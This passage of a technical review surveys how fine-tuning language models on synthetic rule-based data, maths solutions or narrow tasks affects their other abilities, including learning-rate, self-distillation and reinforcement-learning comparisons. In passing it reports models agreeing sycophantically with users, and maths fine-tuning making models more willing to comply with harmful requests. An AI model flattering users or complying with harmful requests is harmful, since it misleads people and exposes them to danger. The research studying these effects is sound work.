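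Narayan and colleagues tested each model only on the task its template imitated, so the slight losses after 1,000 steps of template training are not forgetting. They didn't measure how the longer training affected other tasks.

### Logic problems with invented facts

A much larger test of rule-bearing data comes from Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*. Their corpus extends the one that Morishita, Morio and colleagues presented in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023), which had 13 deduction rules and a vocabulary of about 15,000 words. The new one has about 50 rules and 100,000 words. A program makes each example as follows:

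1. It builds a random proof of one to eight steps in logical formulas.
2. It adds up to 20 distractors, many of them near copies of the real premises with one part missing.
3. It turns every formula into English with one of many sentence patterns and fills the gaps with randomly chosen content, so that a premise may concern a "Foo star" that nobody has heard of.
4. It asks the model to write out the steps that prove or disprove a given statement from the facts.

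The distractors are meant to keep models from applying a rule when its conditions aren't met. Suppose every training problem gives "F and G" together with "if F and G, then H", and the answer is always H. Nothing in such data shows when H does *not* follow. In preliminary tests, Morishita and colleagues often saw models conclude H from F alone.

They trained Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights on 100,000 examples, each seen once, in 390 steps. The table shows average scores before and after training. The tasks in the last two rows come closest to being unrelated to the training task.

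| Tests | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Maths | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Code | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Common sense, science, reading | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 65.5 | 78.7 | 79.5 |

Gains were smaller on tests less related to logic, but performance did not fall on any group of tests. Most of these prompts included five solved examples, which show the model what kind of answer to give, so format specialisation would have had little chance to appear.

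These results depended on a safeguard. Morishita and colleagues used Recall Adam, an optimiser that pulls the weights back towards their values before fine-tuning. In simplified form it lowers

L_total = L_new + (γ/2) × Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ,base)²

where γ was 4,000 for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger. This resembles the leading term of the KL penalty, with one constant in place of the Fisher matrix, so that it holds every weight equally firmly. Without the safeguard, the models scored below the *untrained* model. So data with a clear rule, great variety and no repeated examples made the models worse overall, after only 390 steps.

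Morishita and colleagues suggest that the invented facts had displaced real ones. That is possible, but the penalty would limit ordinary interference just as well, and they didn't compare the corpus with one containing true facts. The penalty's success also seems at odds with the results Awasthi and colleagues got in small networks, where holding the weights near their starting values hardly reduced spillover when the tasks overlapped heavily. Perhaps the penalty worked better here because logic and general knowledge overlap less.

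They also trained the 8B model on five reduced versions of the corpus, each lacking one feature: the large vocabulary, the distractors, most of the deduction rules, the longer proofs, or the varied wording. Dropping the distractors lowered the logic average from 52.2 to 49.9. On the common sense, science and reading tests, the five resulting models scored 59.3 to 59.5, compared with 60.7 for the untrained model and 61.5 for the model trained on the full corpus. This could mean that variety protects unrelated abilities, but an unreported difference between the reduced runs and the main ones is at least as likely an explanation. Five quite different cuts are unlikely to lower the score by the same two points, and models trained on two older corpora with vocabularies of at most 100 words and only two deduction rules scored 60.8 and 61.3.

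### A narrow rule with no safeguard

The clearest case of harm from a program-generated rule comes from *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026). The study fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model, on questions about people travelling along an edge, such as which way a lake lies from someone heading south on its eastern shore. A program generated 5,760 of these questions from six sentence templates. The model started at 4.38% accuracy, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions, and reached 100% on held-out questions after training on about 78% of the set.

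They fine-tuned 11 versions on different parts of the data, changing all the weights, and measured retention with the option-probability program.

| Benchmark | Before | After (range of 11 models) | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIQA | 71.98 | 65.34 to 70.29 | 50 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.90 | 50.13 to 61.24 | about 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 35.24 | 26.96 to 30.80 | about 25 |

Andreakis and colleagues call these losses minor and say that the scores remain far above chance, but on ARC-Challenge the worst model lost four fifths of its margin over guessing. On ARC-Easy, even the smallest loss, 7.7 points, is more than five times its standard error. A habit of replying "north" to everything can't explain the losses under this kind of scoring.

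Training length may explain part of the difference in how much performance the models kept. The model trained only on the lake template saw 960 questions for five epochs in batches of 8, or 600 steps, and it kept the most performance on PIQA and ARC-Challenge. By the same arithmetic, the other ten trained for about 1,800 steps or more. The comparison is weak because the data also differed and Andreakis and colleagues ran each set-up only once. They didn't measure retention in their later models, one of which trained on 107,520 questions.

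The same experiment contains a clear case of rule contamination. On the east shore of a lake, the water is to the west, but on the east shore of an island, it is to the east. The model trained only on lakes scored 0% on both island templates because it gave the opposite of the right direction every time. When the training data also included one island template, accuracy on the other was 75%.

On StepGame, which requires combining several spatial relations, the 11 models scored between 12.7% and 14.9%, about the same as the original model's 14.2%. A model trained instead on a table that combines two compass relations into a third reached 18.4%, a small gain. Apparently a rule has to match a step that the other task needs in order to help, and sharing a subject isn't enough.

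### Ordinary data in the mix

Mixing in ordinary examples is an easier way to protect other tasks than using a special optimiser. Wei, Huang and colleagues did this in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to stop models from agreeing with whatever the user believes. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into claims, for example that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. A template then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and asked for the model's view. The right answer depends only on whether the claim is true, so the rule is to ignore the user's opinion.

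Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models, with 8 to 540 billion weights, for 1,000 steps on a 5:1 mix of this data and ordinary instruction data. On questions without a right answer, the models then repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10 percentage points less often. All but the smallest also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, although the training data contained no arithmetic. They report no loss on MMLU or on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

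The training worked only if the model already knew whether the claims were true. Otherwise the right answers look random to it, and it has no rule to learn. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every claim that a model misjudged when the prompt left out the user's opinion. Without this filter, the 62-billion-weight model behaved erratically on the sums. Even with the filter, the 8-billion-weight model ended up agreeing with every false sum, perhaps because it had judged many claims correctly only by luck.

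In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) ran a more recent test with far more ordinary text. They trained SmolLM3-3B for 2,400 steps on web text and instruction data, and replaced a fifth of the tokens with generated problems from one of four collections. One was their own set of 50 generators, which cover logic, planning, code and much else. Another came from *REASONING GYM* (2025), which introduced it for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. The scores are averages over five runs. DROP is the reading test, and the last column covers the algorithmic part of BIG-Bench Hard.

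| Generated fifth | MMLU (47 subjects) | DROP (F1) | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.9 | 33.1 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 43.6 | 41.7 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 44.2 | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 42.9 | 32.5 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 42.1 | 31.3 | 42.3 |

The MMLU average leaves out mathematics, formal logic and computer science, so it is a fair measure of unrelated knowledge, and no collection changed it by more than 1.3 points. The larger losses were on BIG-Bench Hard, whose algorithmic tasks resemble the generated problems. Reasoning Gym and SynLogic each lowered that score by about three standard errors. The baseline model was trained for the same number of steps on ordinary data alone, so the table shows the effect of replacing some ordinary text with puzzles, not how far any model had moved from the original.

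Sileo and colleagues also trained smaller models on one kind of generated problem at a time. Grid and board puzzles gave the worst results. Much of the harm they did to the model's predictions on web text came from the length of the examples, which often pair a long board description with a short decision. The effect of length remained when the researchers held the number of generated tokens constant. Some constraint puzzles, including sudoku, also prepared models poorly for BIG-Bench Hard, even after allowing for length.

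Generated answers can also be wrong. An audit by Sileo and colleagues confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators, one of which could print constraints that contradicted its stored solution. A model trained on such examples learns from answers that don't follow from the question.

### When a model writes the data

Other synthetic data comes from a language model instead of a hand-written program, and its rules are whatever regularities that model reproduces. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected such data to strengthen a known shortcut. In MultiNLI, a large dataset on whether one sentence implies another, the answer is usually "yes" if the second sentence uses only words from the first. HANS tests whether models rely on this shortcut, with pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer"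 and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

One copy of Llama-2-7B wrote new MultiNLI-style examples, which were used to train further copies that had already seen between zero and 392,000 real ones. Among pairs labelled as implying, 3.9% had complete word overlap in the model-written data, against 1.6% in the original. But this shortcut was hardly more reliable in the model-written data. With equal numbers of each label, about 91% of the overlapping pairs would be labelled as implying, against 90% in the real data.

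The predicted pattern of rising MultiNLI scores and falling HANS scores appeared at only one of the six starting points. HANS scores were usually somewhat better after training on additional real data than after training on model-written data, but the difference was smaller than Zhang and Pavlick had expected.

They then selected synthetic examples so that word overlap was complete in every pair where the first sentence implied the second, and in no other pair. Accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads fell towards zero. The ordinary synthetic data contained few examples that broke this rule, but apparently enough to prevent such a drop. The result is relevant to the unexplained BoolQ loss, because the matching template also makes overlap perfectly predict the answer. A model of about Mistral-7B's size will follow such a rule even where it is wrong, at least on a task of the same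 form.

### How much variety is enough

The studies so far changed variety along with other things. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied it directly in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, though before pretraining instead of during fine-tuning. They briefly trained a 160-million-weight model on artificial sequences, then pretrained it on web text in which they had replaced some passages with random tokens. The sequences came from small recurrent neural networks with fixed random weights. Each network produces text that looks like noise but has its own patterns.

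The first stage helped little with 1 or 10 such generators, but gains appeared at around 100 and lasted up to 3,000. Training on tokens with no pattern worked no better than skipping the stage. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model learns the quirks of a few generators but needs many to learn to look for structure in general. When the later text contained 30% noise, 100 steps of first-stage training left the model slightly worse off than none, 500 steps worked about best, and more steps brought no further gain.

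Fine-tuning experiments with puzzles give similar but less clear results. When Sileo and colleagues trained on only the 50 Reasoning Gym tasks that had scored best on their development tests, results improved on one logic benchmark but were worse than with the full collection on most others. *Gym-V* (2026), which trains models that read images, reports that training on geometry problems alone lowered scores on algorithmic puzzles by 1.1 points, while training on more varied categories helped other categories more.

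Training on puzzles helps most when the new task needs similar reasoning. In *Lost in Context* (2026), a model fine-tuned on worked solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, improved by 26.7 points at finding shortest paths on five-by-five grids, which it had not practised. Both tasks require a long sequence of legal moves. In *Witness* (2026), training on generated grid puzzles raised the average score on four outside tests of rule inference by 4.1 points (95% interval 2.1 to 6.2). *Orak* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on records of video-game play raised scores on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 0.0% to 8.4% on easy tasks and 12.6% on hard ones. The starting score of exactly zero suggests that part of this gain came from learning how to reply.

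A model's rising score on its training puzzles is a poor guide to how it will do on other tasks. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, from October 2026, trained small models on generated grid puzzles and tested every saved version on ARC-AGI, a set of similar but harder puzzles (unrelated to the ARC science questions). Accuracy on the familiar kinds of puzzle could keep rising while the ARC-AGI score went up and down. The three models' best ARC-AGI scores were 3.5%, 2.75% and 2.0%. Sileo and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on single tasks. Tasks that a model had partly learned helped most on other benchmarks, and tasks it had mastered did not help more. They suggest that mastery sometimes means only that the model has learned a small set of possible answers.

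## How much natural-language fine-tuning costs, and whether the settings are to blame

Most developers fine-tune on ordinary text, so in practice the drop in unrelated abilities after training on natural-language tasks matters more than the drop after training on puzzles or random tokens. Recent measurements of that drop range from less than one point to more than 70. Part of the range arises because researchers count different things as general abilities. They disagree about the rest, with some blaming training on answers that the model didn't write itself and others blaming learning rates that are too high.

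### Answers that flip

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right before fine-tuning and 70 after it. It may have kept all its answers, or it may have lost 15 right answers and gained 15 others. The score is the same either way, but anyone who relied on one of the lost answers is worse off. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count two quantities:

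F = share of questions answered rightly before and wrongly after

B = share of questions answered wrongly before and rightly after

The change in score is B − F. They argue that the facts in a benchmark aren't interchangeable, since knowing one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

The counts also show how far to trust the net change. For n questions that both models answered, its standard error is

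SE = √((F + B − (B − F)²) / n)

If a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after fine-tuning, and 15% of its answers change from right to wrong while another 15% change from wrong to right, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 1.7 percentage points. If 2% change in each direction, it is 0.6 points. An unchanged score is therefore much stronger evidence of no average loss in the second case.

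Some flips are luck. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, the share it gets right by guessing is x = (1 − accuracy)/(k − 1). Harmon and colleagues subtract from F the flips they expect from chance:

F_chance = x_before × (1 − accuracy after)

Take a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and no answer improves. F is 10%, x is 6.7%, and F_chance is 6.7% × 30% = 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

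If the guesses are independent, the formula probably subtracts too little. When the model had to guess on a question before fine-tuning, it usually still has to guess afterwards, and those guesses are wrong 75% of the time, not 30%. That would put chance flips at 5%. But a lightly fine-tuned model may often repeat its old guess, which makes chance flips rarer. The models also chose their words with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would flip a few answers between two runs.

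Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, comparing each with its starting point on 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far below what they expected from earlier experiments on learning tasks in sequence. Training a model to follow instructions lowered scores most on questions about culture and general knowledge and raised them most in maths. Larger models forgot less. Some losses came from the form of the reply. For example, a model specialised in code might answer a question about the president and then carry on into a program, which made the answer hard for the marking script to find.

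These were mostly developers' own full training runs, on large and varied data. Fine-tuning on one narrow task is a harder case.

### A fall of 33 points

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from HyperRepair's, compares 19 fine-tuned models with their parents, the models they were fine-tuned from. Sixteen are popular downloads, eight specialised in maths and eight in code. The team trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. Scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. The table shows some of the results, with asterisks marking the fine-tuned tasks and the team's remedy in the last column.

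| Models and test | Parent | Fine-tuned | With remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths: contest problems* | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Maths: IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Maths: school problems in several languages | 90.6 | 50.2 | 87.5 |
| Code: programming problems* | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Code: IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Code: questions within a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Code: planning | 77.0 | 65.9 | 78.8 |
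| Nutrition: replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Nutrition: noticing that a message isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

The average fall of 33.2 points is an unweighted average of eleven general scores. It drops to 23.7 without the two nutrition scores, which fell by 75 and 76 points. Both nutrition losses are clear cases of format specialisation, since the models answered almost everything with nutrients and in English. One replied to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. Several of the other scores also depend on format, such as writing exactly three comment lines in a program. But format alone can't easily explain the 34-point fall on questions within a conversation.

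The remedy needs no training:

1. The fine-tuned model answers the query.
2. A program gives the parent model the query, that answer and a fixed instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.
3. The parent writes the final reply.

Tang and colleagues measure success much as Abro and Tahir measured repair, by the share of the gap between the worse and the better model that the remedy closes. On average, the remedy closed 94.2% of the gap on general abilities and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. It works even when one query needs both general abilities and the fine-tuned skill. In one example, a fine-tuned model solved a polynomial problem but wrote a capital R, although the user had asked for lower case only. The parent model kept the solution and corrected the letter.

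This works because the parent can copy a solution it couldn't have found. The method doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model still has its old abilities, because the parent supplies them. It also requires running both models for every query. Small parents sometimes returned only the boxed result and dropped the wording the user had asked for. On maths problems with formatting rules, the remaining gap was 7.5 points for models with 7 billion weights and 1.8 for those with 32 billion.

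### Knowledge tests after training on maths

Models can also lose points on multiple-choice questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned three chat models on LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with long worked solutions. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. The table shows the change in points for seven of the subjects.

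| Subject | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | −11.97 | −9.80 | −9.29 |
| Physics | −5.70 | −5.24 | −0.54 |
| Chemistry | −5.39 | −6.36 | −0.62 |
| Computer science | −0.97 | −4.88 | −3.66 |
| Law | −3.72 | −0.19 | −1.73 |
| Maths | −0.89 | −2.89 | +1.41 |
| History | −0.26 | +0.26 | −0.79 |

Llama's score fell in all 14 subjects, by 2.7 points on average, and Gemma's fell in 12, with an average change of −1.5 points. A typical subject has fewer than a thousand questions, so a change of one or two points in one subject could be chance, but a fall in all 14 is very unlikely to be. All three models lost a lot of points in engineering. Qwen lost points even on the maths questions, although its score on a separate maths test rose from 74.7% to 81.3%.

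Before any training, Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which subjects the model would get worse at. They put two solved LIMO problems in the original model's prompt and used a sparse autoencoder to find the 100 internal features that changed most. Then they scored each subject by how strongly its questions involve those features. The scores had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.81 with the size of the losses, but they calculated it only on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation.

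The training description gives no learning rate, but it lists ten epochs in batches of 256, which is at most about 40 steps for 817 examples. Such a short run may have ended while the models' scores were temporarily low. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without chat training, on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions, and tested it throughout eight epochs, or 640 steps. Its scores for code, science and following instructions first fell, then recovered and passed their starting values. As the scores fell, its answers became very long and kept following unproductive paths. The answers shortened again as the scores rose.

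| Test | Before | After 8 epochs, good solutions | After 8 epochs, NuminaMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 37.5 | 55.1 | 20.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 44.1 | 63.3 | 38.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 74.4 | 59.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 52.8 |

The same training on NuminaMath, another set of maths problems with lower-quality solutions, lowered all four scores. Maths data in natural language can therefore help or harm the same unrelated tests, depending on how the solutions are written. Even solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game, raised the code score to 43.8 and the science score to 53.0 when they included long reasoning, although IFEval fell to 61.3. Part of the gains must come from a raw model learning how to answer questions at all. But the training made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

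Fine-tuning on broad, ordinary-language instruction data can leave benchmark scores intact. After fine-tuning on the NousHermes dataset, Llama-2-7B's average over the eight benchmarks used by Narayan and colleagues rose from 67.61 to 69.09. Its score fell only on LAMBADA, by 0.9 points.

### Answers that the model didn't write

In ordinary fine-tuning, the training answers come from people or from another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Training is on-policy when the data comes from the current version of the model, and off-policy when it comes from elsewhere.

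In *RL's Razor* (September 2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argued that this difference explains much of the forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, comparing ordinary fine-tuning on each task with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. Because settings affect the result, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and six older benchmarks. As the new score rose, the old scores barely moved with reinforcement learning but fell with fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with a sharp loss.

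They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the base model's probabilities and the trained model's on prompts from the *new* task. The KL penalty used with replay has the same formula but applies it to different text. To test the predictor thoroughly, they used a small image network that had learned to recognise clothes and to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. For the digits, any answer that was correctly odd or even counted as right. After further training on the digits alone, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, whereas measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

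A numerical example shows why reinforcement learning might keep this divergence small. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time and spreads the other half over four correct wordings, with probabilities 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Training that only rewards correctness can reach a perfect score by doubling all four probabilities. The divergence of the new model from the old is then log 2, or 0.69. Training on a dataset that always uses the fourth wording moves all the probability to that wording. The divergence is then log(1/0.05), or 3.0, although the model is no more accurate than the first. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting point.

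Two experiments support this account. In the first, ordinary fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the image network's own predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, a method that samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones retained about as much as full reinforcement learning, so the protection does not come from learning from mistakes.

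*Retaining by Doing* (2025), by Howard Chen and three colleagues, independently reached the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises the argument using the two directions of the KL divergence. Ordinary fine-tuning averages over the training data, so it penalises the model for giving low probability to anything in that data, however different it is from what the model would write. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers, so it doesn't penalise the model for missing correct answers that it would never have written.

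*Retaining by Doing* also tested versions in between. Fine-tuning on answers that the model writes afresh at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting, but fine-tuning on answers that the original model wrote once, before training, caused severe forgetting. The second result is hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. By the mathematics in the numerical example, the original model's own correct answers are the closest perfect target, so training on them should cause little forgetting. Something other than the distance of the answers must have caused the forgetting, and the size of the training steps is an obvious candidate.

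Reinforcement learning needs a program that can mark answers, which many tasks lack. Shenfeld and a second group of colleagues therefore proposed self-distillation in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), which needs only example answers. Joshi and colleagues describe each step:

1. The model being trained, the student, writes its own answer to a prompt.
2. A teacher reads the prompt, the example answer and the student's answer, and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position of the student's answer. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student.
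3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The example answer thus affects the student only through the teacher's reaction to text that the student wrote.

### The same tasks with smaller steps

Joshi and colleagues replied that the settings were mostly to blame. They repeated experiments from the self-distillation paper and from *Retaining by Doing*, first with settings close to the originals and then with a lower learning rate and smaller batches.

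In the tool-use experiment, Qwen2.5-7B starts at 41.2% on the new task and averages 65.0% on six older benchmarks.

| Training | Tool use | Older benchmarks | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, rate 0.00005, batches of 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 |
| Fine-tuning, rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| Self-distillation | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 |

With the gentler settings, the model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, which is one question on the 97-question test, and 9.27 points higher on the older benchmarks. The gentler run did not simply train less, because it took four times as many steps at a fifth of the learning rate, and its learning rates add up to about 80% of the other run's total. This fits the earlier finding that larger steps make a model's internal features drift further for the same progress.

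The reruns of *Retaining by Doing* cover two Llama chat models, with 8 billion and 1 billion weights, and two new tasks. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average change on five other tasks, in points.

| New task and model | Original rate, batches of 128 | Lower rate, batches of 16 or 32 | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, 8 billion | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
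| IFEval, 8 billion | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| MMLU, 1 billion | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| IFEval, 1 billion | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The original learning rates, 0.00005 for the larger model and 0.0001 for the smaller, come from the published training script. In the first row, the model learned more at the lower rate and no longer lost 33 points. If *Retaining by Doing* also used a high rate when training on the original model's own answers, that could explain its puzzling result too.

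Joshi and colleagues then ran a full sweep on Qwen2.5-7B, with seven learning rates and three batch sizes. For self-distillation they tried every combination at two speeds of updating the teacher, which doubled the number of runs. They selected the settings with the largest value of

gain on the new task + change on nine older categories

The older categories include code, maths, following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

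| New task | Fine-tuning: gain / loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain / loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar-exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

On the first two tasks, the methods are about equally good. If a developer chooses settings by the new task alone, as is usual, fine-tuning on chemistry gains another 2.2 points on that task but loses another 7.1 on other tasks. Self-distillation also loses more there, but less than fine-tuning does, at another 3.2 points. On tool use, Joshi and colleagues had to choose settings and report results on the same 97 questions, so those gains are probably a little too high.

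Most of the decline was in written answers. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on the five free-response categories, depending on the task and the method, and by 3 to 8 points on the four categories with fixed options. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both forms, which would help to separate lost knowledge from trouble writing an acceptable answer.

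Testing every candidate setting on nine categories takes a lot of compute. Testing on only three of them (MMLU, maths and refusals) led to the same choice as testing on all nine for every task. A short search that starts with the smallest batch size and lowers the learning rate whenever older scores fall by more than two points needed four training runs instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use and came within 2.7 points of the best for the bar exam.

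### Tying the learning rate to the loss

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin and colleagues, ICLR 2026) found that a smaller learning rate can limit the harm with little loss of performance on the new task. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later tested a smaller learning rate on a task where it works badly, in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They taught two models facts about 200 invented authors and measured the average change on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval and MMLU. Each table cell gives accuracy on the new facts, then that average change.

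| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 53.5 / 0.0 | 52.8 / 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| Fine-tuning at a small rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 / −7.4 | 82.0 / −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

FINCH is their own method, a schedule that changes the learning rate during training. Its rationale starts from the agreement term. One step can raise another task's loss by at most the learning rate times the lengths of the two gradients, plus a smaller second-order part. The gradient of the new task comes from the difference between the model's predictions and the right answers, and they show that its length is at most a constant times the square root of the loss L. Hence

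forgetting per step ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

for some constants C₁ and C₂. With a fixed learning rate η, the limit is highest at the start, when the model is worst at the new task. FINCH keeps it level by setting

η = η_base / √L

where L is a running average over recent batches and η can't exceed 0.00005. When the loss is 4, the rate is half of what it is at a loss of 1, and when the loss is 0.25 it is double. On Narayan and colleagues' rule-free data, if the program draws new tokens at every step, the loss can't fall below 10.4, so this schedule would never let the rate reach a third of η_base.

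Over two models and three tasks (the invented authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician), the average changes add up to a loss of 61.9 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of about 93%. When Qwen was fine-tuned on the invented authors, FINCH also cut its loss on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 13.9 points to 2.6. FINCH had less effect on the error in Qwen's stated confidence, which rose by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 after ordinary fine-tuning.

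The 93% probably overstates FINCH's advantage over well-chosen ordinary settings. Prashant and colleagues chose each competing method's settings only by its score on the new task, and Joshi and colleagues showed that this criterion favours runs that forget more. The table also has only one small-rate run per model, so it doesn't show whether an intermediate rate, or more steps in smaller batches, would have come close to FINCH. The worst-case limit on forgetting applies to plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW.

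Still, the small-rate results show that a low learning rate can fail because the model learns too little. Joshi and colleagues saw a milder version of this on chemistry, where a third epoch at a low rate didn't match the gains from two epochs at a higher one. Ren and colleagues found that after one epoch on long maths solutions, a smaller rate led to smaller gains on other kinds of task.

### How much of the on-policy advantage remains

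The reply by Joshi and colleagues shows that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have to cause losses of 20 to 33 points on these tasks. The same models trained on the same answers lost less than 4 points with other settings. Training on somebody else's answers therefore isn't enough on its own to cause catastrophic forgetting.

On the bar exam, however, no settings gave fine-tuning both a large gain and a small loss. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points on the older categories, fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5. Self-distillation also did better in Qwen2.5-14B, a model twice the size, where it gained 24.6 points and lost 3.0, while the best fine-tuning run gained 19.9 and lost 5.3. In the smaller model, fine-tuning cut the maths score from 72.3% to 52.9%, while self-distillation left it at 70.0%. Fine-tuning may do worse here because the training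 answers contain legal explanations written by another model, which may be very different from what Qwen would write. But both methods cut the IFEval score by about 23 points.

Self-distillation also kept forgetting mild over a wider range of learning rates on all three tasks, which matters to a developer who can't test many rates. It takes about 1.9 times the computation of training.

The case for reinforcement learning is less clear. In the reruns, the model with one billion weights still forgot less with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning, by 2.6 points on one task and 3.6 on the other. Joshi and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with one setting per experiment, so a sweep might improve its results. They didn't rerun *RL's Razor*, which had compared the methods over many settings and found that fine-tuning on the same chemistry dataset lost old abilities quickly as it approached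 high accuracy. The model there was less than half the size, and the comparison is only as reliable as the range of learning rates it covered. In the survey by Harmon and colleagues, models trained on worked reasoning showed similar forgetting with reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning, so the survey reports the two groups together.

The reply also doesn't address the link between forgetting and KL divergence. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would identify harmful runs without testing older abilities. They tracked the training loss and how far the weights had moved, but neither distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found that weight movement predicted forgetting poorly. Their best predictor was the KL divergence on the new task's prompts, which a developer can compute during training with only the base model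 for comparison. Joshi and colleagues don't list it among the signals they tried. Computing it for the runs in their sweep would show whether it identifies the harmful ones, and whether a lower learning rate protects a model by keeping this divergence small.
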